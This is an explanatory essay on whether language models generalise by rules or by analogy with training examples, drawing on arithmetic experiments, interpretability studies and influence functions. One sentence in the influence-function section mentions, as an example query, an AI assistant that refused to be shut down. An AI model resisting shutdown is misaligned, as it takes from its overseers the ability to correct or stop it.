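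They define two kinds of reasoning by how such a removal affects accuracy. A model reasons from cases if it becomes much less accurate on a question when similar examples are removed from its training data. It reasons from rules if the removal makes little difference, provided the remaining examples are enough to learn the rule. This is the retraining test for exemplars, applied to a whole region of examples at once. "Case-based" describes only the model's behaviour here and doesn't mean the model searches a list of stored sums.

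Applying a rule also requires some memorised facts. Someone who adds 42 and 57 digit by digit has to know that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. Hu and colleagues call these facts unit rules. They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite number of unit rules, which a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. A model that can do 42 + 57 only because that sum was in its training data needs a separate unit rule for every pair of numbers.

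### The held-out square

The experiment used five tasks, each with two numbers as input.

| Task | Range of inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 to 99 | 42 + 57 = 99 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 0 to 112 | 100 + 20 = 7 |
| Addition in base 9 | 0 to 99, written in base 9 | 5 + 6 = 12 |
| Linear regression (*a* + 2*b* + 3) | 0 to 99 | 10 and 20 give 53 |
| Chickens and rabbits | up to 99 heads | 10 heads and 28 legs make 4 rabbits and 6 chickens |

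Most of the results come from GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and GPT-2-medium, which has 355 million. Both had already learned from ordinary text, and Hu and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them further) on one task at a time. When trained on a random 70% of a task's questions, the models got all the remaining questions right.

The researchers then held out a square of the addition table instead of a random sample. For ordinary addition, they removed 441 of the 10,000 sums, those in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The models now trained on more than 95% of the table, and every number still appeared in the training data. They answered correctly near the edges of the square, where training sums were close by, but failed towards the middle.

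Holes also appeared when the square was somewhere else. GPT-2 got every held-out sum right when the square's side was 10, but its accuracy fell as the side grew to 20, 30 and 40. GPT-2-medium did better than GPT-2 on the larger squares but slightly worse on the smallest. The hole remained when the range of numbers was extended to 500, with a square of side 100, and when some training sums were repeated so that every number and digit occurred equally often.

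Hu and colleagues ran the same test on modular addition, in the setting where other researchers had found the clock and pizza circuits. They trained five one-layer transformers on sums modulo 59, leaving out a 16-by-16 square of pairs in the middle. The training set contained about 92% of all pairs, whereas 80% is enough when the pairs are chosen at random. The networks showed some grokking, but they stayed far less accurate on the held-out sums than on the training sums, and all five had holes.

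A network that had fully learned the clock algorithm would have no hole, because the algorithm works the same way for every pair of numbers. These networks must have learned something else, or learned the clock only imperfectly. Since the researchers didn't examine the embeddings, it is unclear whether the networks had formed circles. The result does show that whether a network learns a general algorithm depends on both the number of training examples and whether the missing examples are scattered or lie together.

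### What a hole can show

The square removes the neighbours of 50 + 50 if sums count as close when both their first numbers and their second numbers are close. But the training data still contains 78 other sums with a total of 100, such as 30 + 70 and 1 + 99. A learner that compared sums by their totals would copy the answer from any of these and pass the test, even though it relied entirely on stored examples. The kernel machine that learned modular addition by adjusting its measure of similarity might pass for the same reason.

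A hole is therefore evidence that a network relies on neighbours in number space, but the absence of a hole isn't evidence that it has learned a rule. To rule out analogy, researchers would have to remove the neighbours under every plausible measure of similarity, or find out which measure the network uses.

A network that learned rules might also fail the test if removing the square from the training data removed something it needed. The square from 40 to 60 contains every sum in which both numbers have 4 or 5 as their tens digit, so a network that learned a separate table for adding tens digits would never see 4 + 4, 4 + 5 or 5 + 5. A square from 45 to 55 leaves some of these sums in the training data, such as 41 + 42, so missing digit pairs could also help to explain why GPT-2 coped with small squares. But a network missing those pairs should fail on 41 + 41 as well as on 49 + 49, whereas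 GPT-2 mostly failed away from the edges of the square. When GPT-2 answered directly, the location of its failures fits generalisation from similar numbers better.

### When the model writes out its working

Missing digits matter much more when the network writes out its working. Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to add digit by digit, writing down each step and carry before the answer, a technique known as a scratchpad. This raised accuracy on squares of side 20 or more, but slightly lowered it on the smallest square. The hole also turned into triangles whose long sides followed the boundary where a sum begins to need a carry.

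| Held-out sum | Units | Tens | GPT-2's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 + 43 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | right |
| 47 + 48 | 7 + 8 = 5, carry 1 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | wrong |
| 57 + 58 | 7 + 8 = 5, carry 1 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 1, carry 1 | wrong |

The network could learn 4 + 4 = 8 from the units column of sums such as 14 + 24. It could not learn 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, because nothing is carried into the units column and the square had removed every sum with that step in the tens column. The network succeeded when each step of the working had occurred in training, and failed otherwise.

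Hu and colleagues took this as further evidence against rules, because the model repeats steps it has seen and does not extend them. But adding two digits and a possible carry has only 200 cases, so by their own definition a model that knows all of them is rule-based. The square removed four of these cases, counting 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 separately. GPT-2 with a scratchpad therefore looks like a network that composes small rules but hasn't learned a few of the cases. A person would work out 4 + 5 by adding one to 4 + 4, which GPT-2 didn't do. Even so, this behaviour is very different from answering 47 + 48 by analogy with 39 + 48.

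### Reciting the rules

Hu and colleagues proposed rule-following fine-tuning as a remedy. The prompt contains a short program for adding two numbers digit by digit. The model learns to copy each line of the program before executing it, and to write down the new value of every variable. To add 59 and 13, for example, it removes the 9 and the 3 from the ends of two lists of digits, adds them, writes down 2 and carries 1.

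The training sums had one to five digits, and the test sums were longer. GPT-3.5-turbo, trained on only 100 examples, got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right, over 40 percentage points more than with an ordinary scratchpad. Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, needed far more training examples. It got 91% of nine-digit sums right, but less than 40% when trained with an ordinary scratchpad.

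Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the line-by-line quotations from the training data. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference. The benefit seems to come from writing out what each step does, so that the model doesn't have to work it out from text much further back. The remaining errors were also mistakes in carrying out a step. The models always chose the right line of the program, but they sometimes removed two digits from a list instead of one, more often as the numbers grew longer.

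This is rule composition, but much of it takes place in the text the model writes. At each step, the model only has to copy a line, remove a digit or add two digits, and it has seen many examples of each. It could do these by rule or by analogy, so success on 12-digit sums doesn't show that fine-tuning gave the model an internal rule for addition.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in four models that had learned it from ordinary training text: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found the parts of each model that affect its answers to short arithmetic questions, then examined individual neurons in those parts. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on these questions.

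Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For subtraction, one neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. The question 226 − 68 activates several such neurons, and each adds a little to the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type.

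To test the explanation, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern and retested the model on questions it had answered correctly. Accuracy fell further on questions that fitted the pattern than on those that didn't. On fitting questions, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, which limited the fall. Accuracy fell much more steeply when the researchers switched off neurons for several of the patterns that a question fitted.

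They also checked how the mechanism develops in Pythia-6.9B, which has public copies from different stages of training. The final heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. Even in the first copy that was good at arithmetic, accuracy depended on neurons of this kind.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the result as something between an algorithm and memorisation. It is closer to rules than to analogy. A neuron that responds to any even first number encodes a pattern with a condition, and the model combines these patterns by adding logits. But some neurons don't respond to every question that meets their condition, so they are imperfect rules at best. The model's wrong answers seem to come from this kind of weakness. Questions it got wrong matched slightly more heuristics than questions it got right, but the heuristics gave less total support to the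 correct answer.

The experiments don't show which training examples produced each neuron. A very narrow heuristic could be little more than a memory of a few similar sums from the training data, and testing this would require retraining the model without those sums.

### A rough estimate and a last digit

A 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found two parallel paths for addition. One estimates the size of the sum, while the other determines its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, which leaves only 95.

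A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the paper that reports this study, describes the second path as a lookup table. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. This is a small rule, since it applies to both 36 + 59 and 216 + 9. The rough path looks more like similarity because it gives nearby sums nearly the same estimate, so the mechanism as a whole is a mixture of the two.

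If GPT-2 worked the same way, removing a square of sums should affect the two paths differently. The training data would still contain hundreds of sums with the last digits 6 and 9, but none that add similar numbers to get a total of the right size. GPT-2 should then get the last digit right more often than the tens digit. The reported accuracy of whole answers can't show whether this happened.

The study's method also limits what one can conclude. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method, which traces the steps in a "replacement model" where more interpretable components stand in for parts of the original. These components are trained to imitate the parts they replace, but they could reach the same output in a different way.

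### Numbers on a helix

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark give a more unified account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a study of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 27, for example, is at position 1 on the circle with period 2, at 2 on the circle with period 5, at 7 on the circle with period 10 and at 27 on the circle with period 100. Combining the line with a circle gives a helix, the shape of a screw thread.

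The models add two numbers by combining the numbers' helices into the helix of the sum, much as the clock algorithm adds angles. In GPT-J, attention heads first bring both numbers to the end of the question. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal state with a helix calculated from their formula, the replacement kept much of the original state's effect on the answer. This also worked for numbers they had not used to fit the formula.

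The circles make the calculation less sensitive to noise. When the researchers added numbers along the best-fitting straight line in GPT-J's representation and chose the nearest answer, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, even though the numbers lay almost exactly on the line. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

This mechanism is a rule because it handles all pairs of numbers the same way. But the account is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix of the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which may also use other methods.

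Their account also overlaps with the bag of heuristics. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as one small rule among many or as a part that reads the circle with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models also use features other than these periodic ones. The disagreement is partly about how much of the mechanism a single formula can cover, and partly about how to describe the same neurons.

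The helix also gives an example of a different measure of similarity. In GPT-J's early representations, the similarity between numbers rises and falls with a period of 10, so 27 resembles 37 in ways that it doesn't resemble 28. A learner that compared sums by this measure could find useful neighbours far outside the held-out square. It would probably get the last digit right and sometimes be off by ten.

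GPT-J makes this kind of mistake. When it answers with a wrong number, that number is exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failures to carry caused these errors, and suggest that the model has trouble turning the helix of the sum into an answer. The errors don't distinguish between a rule that the model carries out imprecisely and a comparison with stored sums, since either could produce them.

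### One module for several tasks

Better evidence for a general rule comes from tasks that don't look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle in which it represents the months.

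The addition takes place in layer 18, where the same small group of neurons handles ordinary sums and calculations with months, weekdays and hours. The researchers identified 28 such neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in that part reduced it only to 86%, mostly because the model made more mistakes when both numbers were large.

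Feucht and colleagues then copied the model's internal result from one task into another. When they copied the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model often answered February. When they copied the state for six months after August into a sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. States from questions that led to the ninth and the twenty-first month produced 9 and 21, even though both months are September. A model that answered by analogy with similar questions about months would not need these separate numbers.

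This looks like a rule that the model composes with others. One step turns a month into a number, another adds, and a third turns the sum back into a month. But Feucht and colleagues studied only the addition in detail, and only in one model. To change the answers by adjusting the circles, they had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal. Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The conversion back to a month could still rely on memorised examples, and it is a frequent source of error. When the model got questions about months wrong, the internal sum was still correct in 63% of the tests.

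### Holes in larger and later models

The holes are less clear in larger models, especially those that learned some arithmetic before the experiment. To rule out earlier learning, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on base-9 addition. It got 30% of the sums in the held-out square right, compared with 92% when the test sums were chosen at random. A larger data set, with numbers up to 699, raised accuracy on random test sums to 100%, but the model still failed in a large area of the square.

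In that experiment, which used base 9, the model correctly answered 788 for 400 + 388 but gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400. Hu and colleagues attribute the error to the model's reliance on closely related sums. Missing digits explain it equally well, because the square contained every sum in which both numbers had a 4 in the hundreds place.

When Hu and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B instead, there was no obvious hole. The errors lay along diagonal bands of sums with similar totals, both inside and outside the square. They acknowledge that this isn't evidence for case-based reasoning, but they don't accept it as evidence for rules either. The model might depend on examples elsewhere in the table, or its original training data might have included base-9 addition. Its accuracy also fell from 92% on four-digit numbers to 51% on six-digit numbers. When they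 replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, the hole returned.

The result with letters suggests that the pretrained model's skill was tied to familiar digits and not to a procedure it could apply to any symbols. But the test can't refute the case-based account if a hole supports it and a missing hole only means that the relevant examples are somewhere else. To make the account testable, researchers would have to say in advance which examples a model depends on, just as they have to specify the rules they allow.

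GPT-3.5-turbo, the most capable model in the study, showed only a small drop in accuracy. It got 97.5% of the held-out sums right, compared with nearly 100% after training on a random selection. The held-out square covered 18.5% of the base-9 sums with numbers up to 699.

Examples in the prompt gave clearer evidence that similarity matters. Hu and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5-turbo ten worked sums in base 9, five chosen at random and five that differed from the question in a single digit. In all 14 questions they analysed, removing the similar examples hurt the model's performance more than removing the random ones. They chose these questions because the model could rarely answer them without examples, so the result may not apply to tasks it already knows.

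In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how far such skills extend beyond the training range in Llama 3.1 8B, which is a different question from whether a model can fill a gap in the middle. They used the same kind of question about months, with larger numbers. For each question, they calculated a total by adding the number of months to the starting month's number, counting January as 1. The model was always right when the total was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the time over all totals up to 96.

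Fine-tuning on questions with totals up to 24 raised overall accuracy to 71.9%. The improvement was largest within that range and for totals from 25 to 36, the next cycle of 12. If the model generalises by similarity, accuracy should fall with distance from the training data, but a rule that works less precisely for large numbers would produce the same pattern.

Todd and colleagues also trained the model without showing it any correct answers. They only adjusted its internal representations so that the month and the number in each question lay more exactly on the circles used for addition. Training this way on the same range of totals gave 73.3% accuracy, slightly better than training on answers. This supports the view that the model uses the circles to add. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%, so the training must also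 have changed something else. It may have changed how the model converts the sum to a month, a step that often failed in the experiments by Feucht and colleagues even when the addition had worked.

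## What analogy would mean for interpretability

A full explanation of why a network put "an" before *ombrel* would depend on whether the network used a rule or analogy. If it used a rule, the explanation is a circuit that detects initial vowels and raises the logit of "an". The same circuit explains *apple*, *idea* and every other noun with an initial vowel. If it used analogy, the explanation is a similarity measure together with the examples that influenced the choice, perhaps *umbrella* with 60% of the weight and *omelette* with 25%. For *apple*, the measure would be the same but the examples would differ.

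Research on circuits assumes that networks contain general mechanisms. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) trace this assumption to a basic hypothesis of deep learning, that networks generalise because they use the same computation for many inputs. Researchers break the network into components, describe what each one does, and test the descriptions. But Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more broadly, as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Knowing how a network measures similarity and which examples it relies on could also meet that definition.

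### When a search for circuits returns a list

Suppose a network has learned a thousand nouns and chooses articles by similarity. Researchers who look for the parts of the network that matter for *ombrel* will find some that respond to words like *umbrella*. For the invented noun *iglet*, they will find others that respond to words like *igloo*. They can describe each finding as a small rule, such as "*an* before words resembling *umbrella*", that is correct for a handful of words. After a hundred nouns, they will have a long list of special cases with overlapping conditions, much like the heuristics found for arithmetic. They will still lack the measure of similarity, which determines where each special case ends.

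Vaintrob hoped that learning by analogy would simplify causal analysis in some settings. He had noted in the same essay that nested ANDs and ORs might not fully describe how networks generalise, and that researchers might need finer causal graphs, which record how each step of a computation affects the others. He did not say why analogy would help, but one plausible reason is that its causal graph is simple. Each example adds separately to the total, so the effect of removing one is easy to calculate. With nested rules, disabling one rule may change nothing until another is disabled as well.

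Analogy makes a network easier to interpret only if each answer depends on few examples. If an answer depends slightly on each of a million documents, a list of those documents is hardly easier to understand than a list of the network's parameters.

### Training examples as features

A small model shows how a network can store examples without keeping a list. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks on inputs made of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which only about ten at a time were not zero. The network compresses an input *x* to two hidden numbers and then tries to restore it:

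*h* = W*x*, *x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*).

Two numbers can't hold 10,000 features, so the network has to give up most of the information.

When the training set was small, a plot of where W placed each feature showed a disorderly scatter, but a plot of the hidden positions of the training examples showed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. Someone who looked only for general features in this network would have seen no structure. When the training set was very large, five features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the other 9,995.

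Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the hidden space each example had to itself:

D*ᵢ* = |*hᵢ*|² / Σⱼ (*ĥᵢ* · *hⱼ*)²,

where *hᵢ* is the example's hidden position and *ĥᵢ* points the same way but has length 1. An example that overlaps with no others scores 1. In a regular polygon of T examples each scores 2/T, so ten examples score 0.2 each. Researchers can calculate the same quantity for features and see which of the two the network represents more distinctly. At intermediate sizes neither picture was clear, and more data made the network worse on new inputs before it made it better.

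Storing examples this way can amount to analogy. Suppose the training examples have length 1 and no features in common, and W holds nothing else. A new input then lands at

*h* = Σᵢ (*xᵢ* · *x*) *hᵢ*,

which is a vote in which each stored example counts according to its overlap with the input. If the overlaps are 0.6 with one example and 0.1 with another, the input lands mostly in the direction of the first. In this task such a vote is useless, because the features occur independently and sharing some of them tells the network nothing about the rest. Words are different, since those with similar beginnings often take the same article.

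The same network can store both examples and general features. Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment, repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example separately and dropped one of the five features. He also found that networks began to learn general features once each feature had occurred roughly ten times. His networks switched between storing examples and learning general features at different sizes from those in the original experiment, and nobody identified why. Henighan and colleagues call their theory naive and leave open whether it applies to real models. They also chose the inputs to make the effect as clear as possible.

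### Influence functions

For a large model, researchers can't simply plot the examples. Influence functions, a form of data attribution, estimate how retraining without each one would change the network's answers. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The influence of a training example on a test question is

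−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train).

L is the loss, or error, and ∇L(train) lists how the loss on the training example changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves in each direction. If the training example gets slightly more weight, the parameters move in proportion to −H⁻¹∇L(train). They move further in flat directions than in sharply curved ones, where moving would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying this movement by ∇L(test) gives the change in the loss on the test question, so a negative value means that the training example helps. Dividing the result by the number of training examples estimates the effect of adding one more copy of the example.

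Without H⁻¹, this would be a plain comparison of gradients, like the one in the neural tangent kernel, but the Hessian can reverse the ranking. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, and its loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. If the gradient is (1, 1) for *ombrel*, (2, 0) for *apple* and (0, 1) for *umbrella*, the plain comparison scores *apple* 2 and *umbrella* 1. With H⁻¹ included, the influences are −0.2 and −1, so *umbrella* matters five times as much as *apple*. The influence of *apple* is smaller because many other words already constrain the parameter it would change.

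A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with two million. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction.

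The inverse of H may also be undefined or meaningless, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with a related matrix that has no downward curvature, and added a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

### Which documents count

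Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how training texts affected the answers of language models with up to 52 billion parameters, large for such a study in 2023. Influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that typical answers didn't come from memorising a few of them. This spread also makes it harder to explain an answer with a short list of training examples.

The kind of similarity that mattered changed with the size of the model. For one question, about an AI assistant that refused to be shut down, the most influential texts in a model with 810 million parameters shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, they included a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Both models could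 be answering by analogy, with the larger one using a more abstract measure of similarity.

Even for the larger models, a text had a significant measured influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero, although the text still stated the same connection.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same approach to compare reasoning with factual recall. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the models' training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked both models to calculate the slope of a line through two points, the smaller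 model to do two-step arithmetic, and the larger one to solve linear equations.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. For the mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero respectively. Some of the missing answers were in the data. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents with the result of a step in the working, but these ranked below the top 500. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model, and all 20 with the 35B model, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes.

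Ruis and colleagues also correlated the influence of all 5 million documents on one question with their influence on another. The average correlation between slope questions in the 7B model was 0.32. The average between the slope questions and a control question that looked similar but needed no calculation was only 0.05. The correlation between factual questions was close to zero, at 0.06 in the 7B model and 0.03 in the 35B model.

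A stricter comparison counts only the pairs of questions that correlate more strongly with each other than any question of the same type does with any question that needs no reasoning.

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedural knowledge from documents that show how to do a calculation, even if the numbers differ. For linear equations, they attribute the correlations mainly to superficial similarities.

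The rule account predicts roughly this. If a model has learned a rule for slopes, every document that taught the rule should matter about equally for every slope question, just as *apple* should matter as much as *umbrella* for *ombrel*. But analogy predicts the same if the model's measure of similarity ignores the numbers, because any worked slope problem then counts as closely similar to any other.

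The layout of the answers may also explain part of the result. The researchers measured influence on the whole answer, including the working, and most of that text is the same across slope questions. Two questions with different results but identically worded working had a correlation of 0.89 in the 35B model, while two with the same result but differently laid-out working had one of 0.55 in the 7B model. Measuring influence on only the digits of each result would separate the calculation from the wording around it.

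In the 35B model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones, which fits less well with the idea that reasoning draws on a broad set of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they say the difference may also be noise.

### How far to trust the estimates

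Influence functions work well for simple models. Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and the two matched closely. But Basu and colleagues found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates were often wrong for deeper networks, and that their accuracy depended on the test example and on whether training had used weight decay.

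Later researchers questioned what these failures meant. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments, including how the estimates were checked. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates approximate the effect of adjusting the finished network to fit the example better, while keeping its parameters and other answers close to what they were, rather than the effect of retraining.

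This defence creates a problem for telling rules from analogy. A document might help a network form a circuit early in training, even if the finished network no longer needs the document to keep that circuit. Retraining without the document could prevent the circuit from forming, but a small adjustment to the finished network would not reveal this. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements of a network's representations. Influence functions may therefore fail to identify the documents that taught a network its rules.

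Ruis and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned a 7B model, removed the most influential documents from the fine-tuning data, and repeated the fine-tuning five times with different random seeds. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by comparing gradients without the Hessian. This shows that the rankings contain information about cause and effect, at least for fine-tuning, but they could still be wrong about pretraining, where the network changes far more.

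Both studies also covered only part of the training data and only the parameters outside the attention layers. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents missing from their sample, although they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. When both of their models answered the same question, the correlation between the two sets of influences averaged only 0.02. They take this as a sign that the larger model relies on very different data, but errors that differ between the models would also lower the correlation.

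### Separating memories from shared machinery

The Hessian can also show which parts of a network serve many inputs and which serve few. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the right weights destroys the memory. But different memories depend on different directions in weight space, so each direction has little curvature on average over many examples. For instance, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one example and zero for 999 others averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for all 1,000 examples averages 2.

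Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire estimated these averages with K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC refines. They split each weight matrix into components that each link one input direction to one output direction. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and tested what the model could still do.

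| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit also removed memories the researchers had not targeted. The original model could complete 99.9% of a set of historical quotations, and the edited one only 16.1%. A competing method, which learns to erase chosen passages, left 60% of the quotations intact. The edited model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

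Of the facts tested, the edited model lost the most accuracy on rare ones. Its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78%, while its accuracy on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, hardly changed. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as before the edit but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares this dependence on memory for arithmetic to people's use of multiplication tables.

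An image classifier provided a clearer case of memories competing with general knowledge. The researchers had given random labels to 10% of its training images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. It also did better on new images.

These results show that some of the model's abilities depend more than others on narrowly used weights, but they don't show that those weights store exemplars. A rule that applies to few inputs would also look flat on average, and Merullo and colleagues note that the flat directions might contain precise structure for arithmetic. Conversely, analogy could partly survive the edit. If *umbrella*, *omelette* and a hundred similar words all changed the same weights in the same way, their combined effect would be a sharply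 curved direction, which the edit would keep. The edit would also keep the machinery that compares inputs, because every input uses it.

### Tests inside a model

Interventions can distinguish between the two accounts better than observations can, as long as researchers choose the measure of similarity in advance. The table shows what each account predicts for a network that puts "an" before *ombrel*.

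| Intervention | Rule about initial vowels | Analogy with similar nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the nouns closest to *ombrel* | Little change | "An" becomes less likely |
| Train briefly on "a umbrella" | Similar shift for all nouns beginning with a vowel | Largest shift for nouns like *ombrel* |
| Switch off parts found using *ombrel* | Errors on all nouns beginning with a vowel | Errors mainly on similar nouns |
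| Change only how the network represents the first sound | The answer switches to "a" | The answer depends on which nouns are now closest |
| Remove flat directions | Choices for new nouns survive | Choices that rest on a few unusual neighbours fail |

Retraining is the most direct test, but it needs a control run that removes the same number of distant nouns beginning with a vowel, because removing any examples might weaken a rule slightly. For large models, researchers could teach a new pattern by fine-tuning and remove examples only from the fine-tuning data.

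Brief training on a wrong example takes much less compute. Suppose it lowers the logit of "an" before *umbrella* by 0.5. If the logit falls by 0.4 before *ombrel* and by 0.05 before *iglet*, the network is probably using similarity. If it falls by about the same amount before both, a shared rule is more likely. If it falls only before *umbrella*, the network would have stored the word as an exception, and researchers would learn little about how it treats new nouns.

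Switching off part of a network can make a real rule appear to have only a small effect, because other parts may support the same answer. It can also make analogy look like a rule, because a network that works by analogy will make mistakes on every noun if researchers happen to disable the machinery that compares words. Researchers should therefore check whether, among nouns that begin with a vowel, the damage depends on similarity to *ombrel*.

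Changing the first sound comes closest to testing the rule's condition. The earlier experiment with artificial embeddings did something similar and produced a nearly all-or-nothing switch between "a" and "an". To test analogy as well, researchers could keep the first sound fixed and move the rest of the representation from near *umbrella* to near *uniform*. Analogy predicts a gradual shift towards "a", whereas a rule about initial vowel letters predicts no change, as does a rule about sounds if the represented sound stays the same.

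Before relying on these tests, researchers could try them on networks whose mechanisms they already know. Sharkey and colleagues discuss such "model organisms" as a way to check interpretability methods. One network could have the vowel rule built into its weights, and another could choose articles by a vote among stored nouns. Both should choose the same articles for ordinary words, so that researchers can distinguish them only by intervening.

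## What happens on unfamiliar inputs

Tests of this kind require access to a network's internals or its training data. It is much easier to give a network an out-of-distribution input, one of a kind that was absent or rare in its training data, and see what it answers. The sums in the held-out square, where GPT-2 failed, are a mild example because training sums surrounded them on all sides. Further from the training data, a network that applies rules should behave differently from one that relies on analogy, though the difference is harder to observe than one might expect.

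### What each account predicts

Suppose a network chooses articles by Nosofsky's formula, with *c* = 1 and a separate vote for every occurrence of a noun. A new noun is at distance 1 from a noun that takes "an" and at distance 3 from one that takes "a". If both occurred equally often in training, "an" gets 88% of the vote. If the "a" noun occurred ten times as often, "a" gets 58%. The network's mistakes should therefore match the answers of similar or very common examples. Its accuracy should fall as inputs move away from the training data, because the nearest examples are then less likely to have the right answer.

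A rule about initial vowels would work for any noun, however strange, as long as the network could detect the vowel. Relational analogy can also work for an input that is very different from a familiar example if the two share a structure, as Hinton's two family trees did.

| | Similarity-based analogy | Rule | Relational analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Falls with distance from the training data | Holds while every part of the rule works | Holds while the structures match |
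| **Typical mistake** | The answer to a similar example | A failed step and its consequences | An answer based on a wrong match |
| **Very common examples** | Pull other answers towards theirs | Matter little once the network has the rule | Help if they reveal the structure |

As with the held-out square, success on a strange input counts against similarity only if researchers know what the network treats as similar.

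### Multiplication from familiar steps

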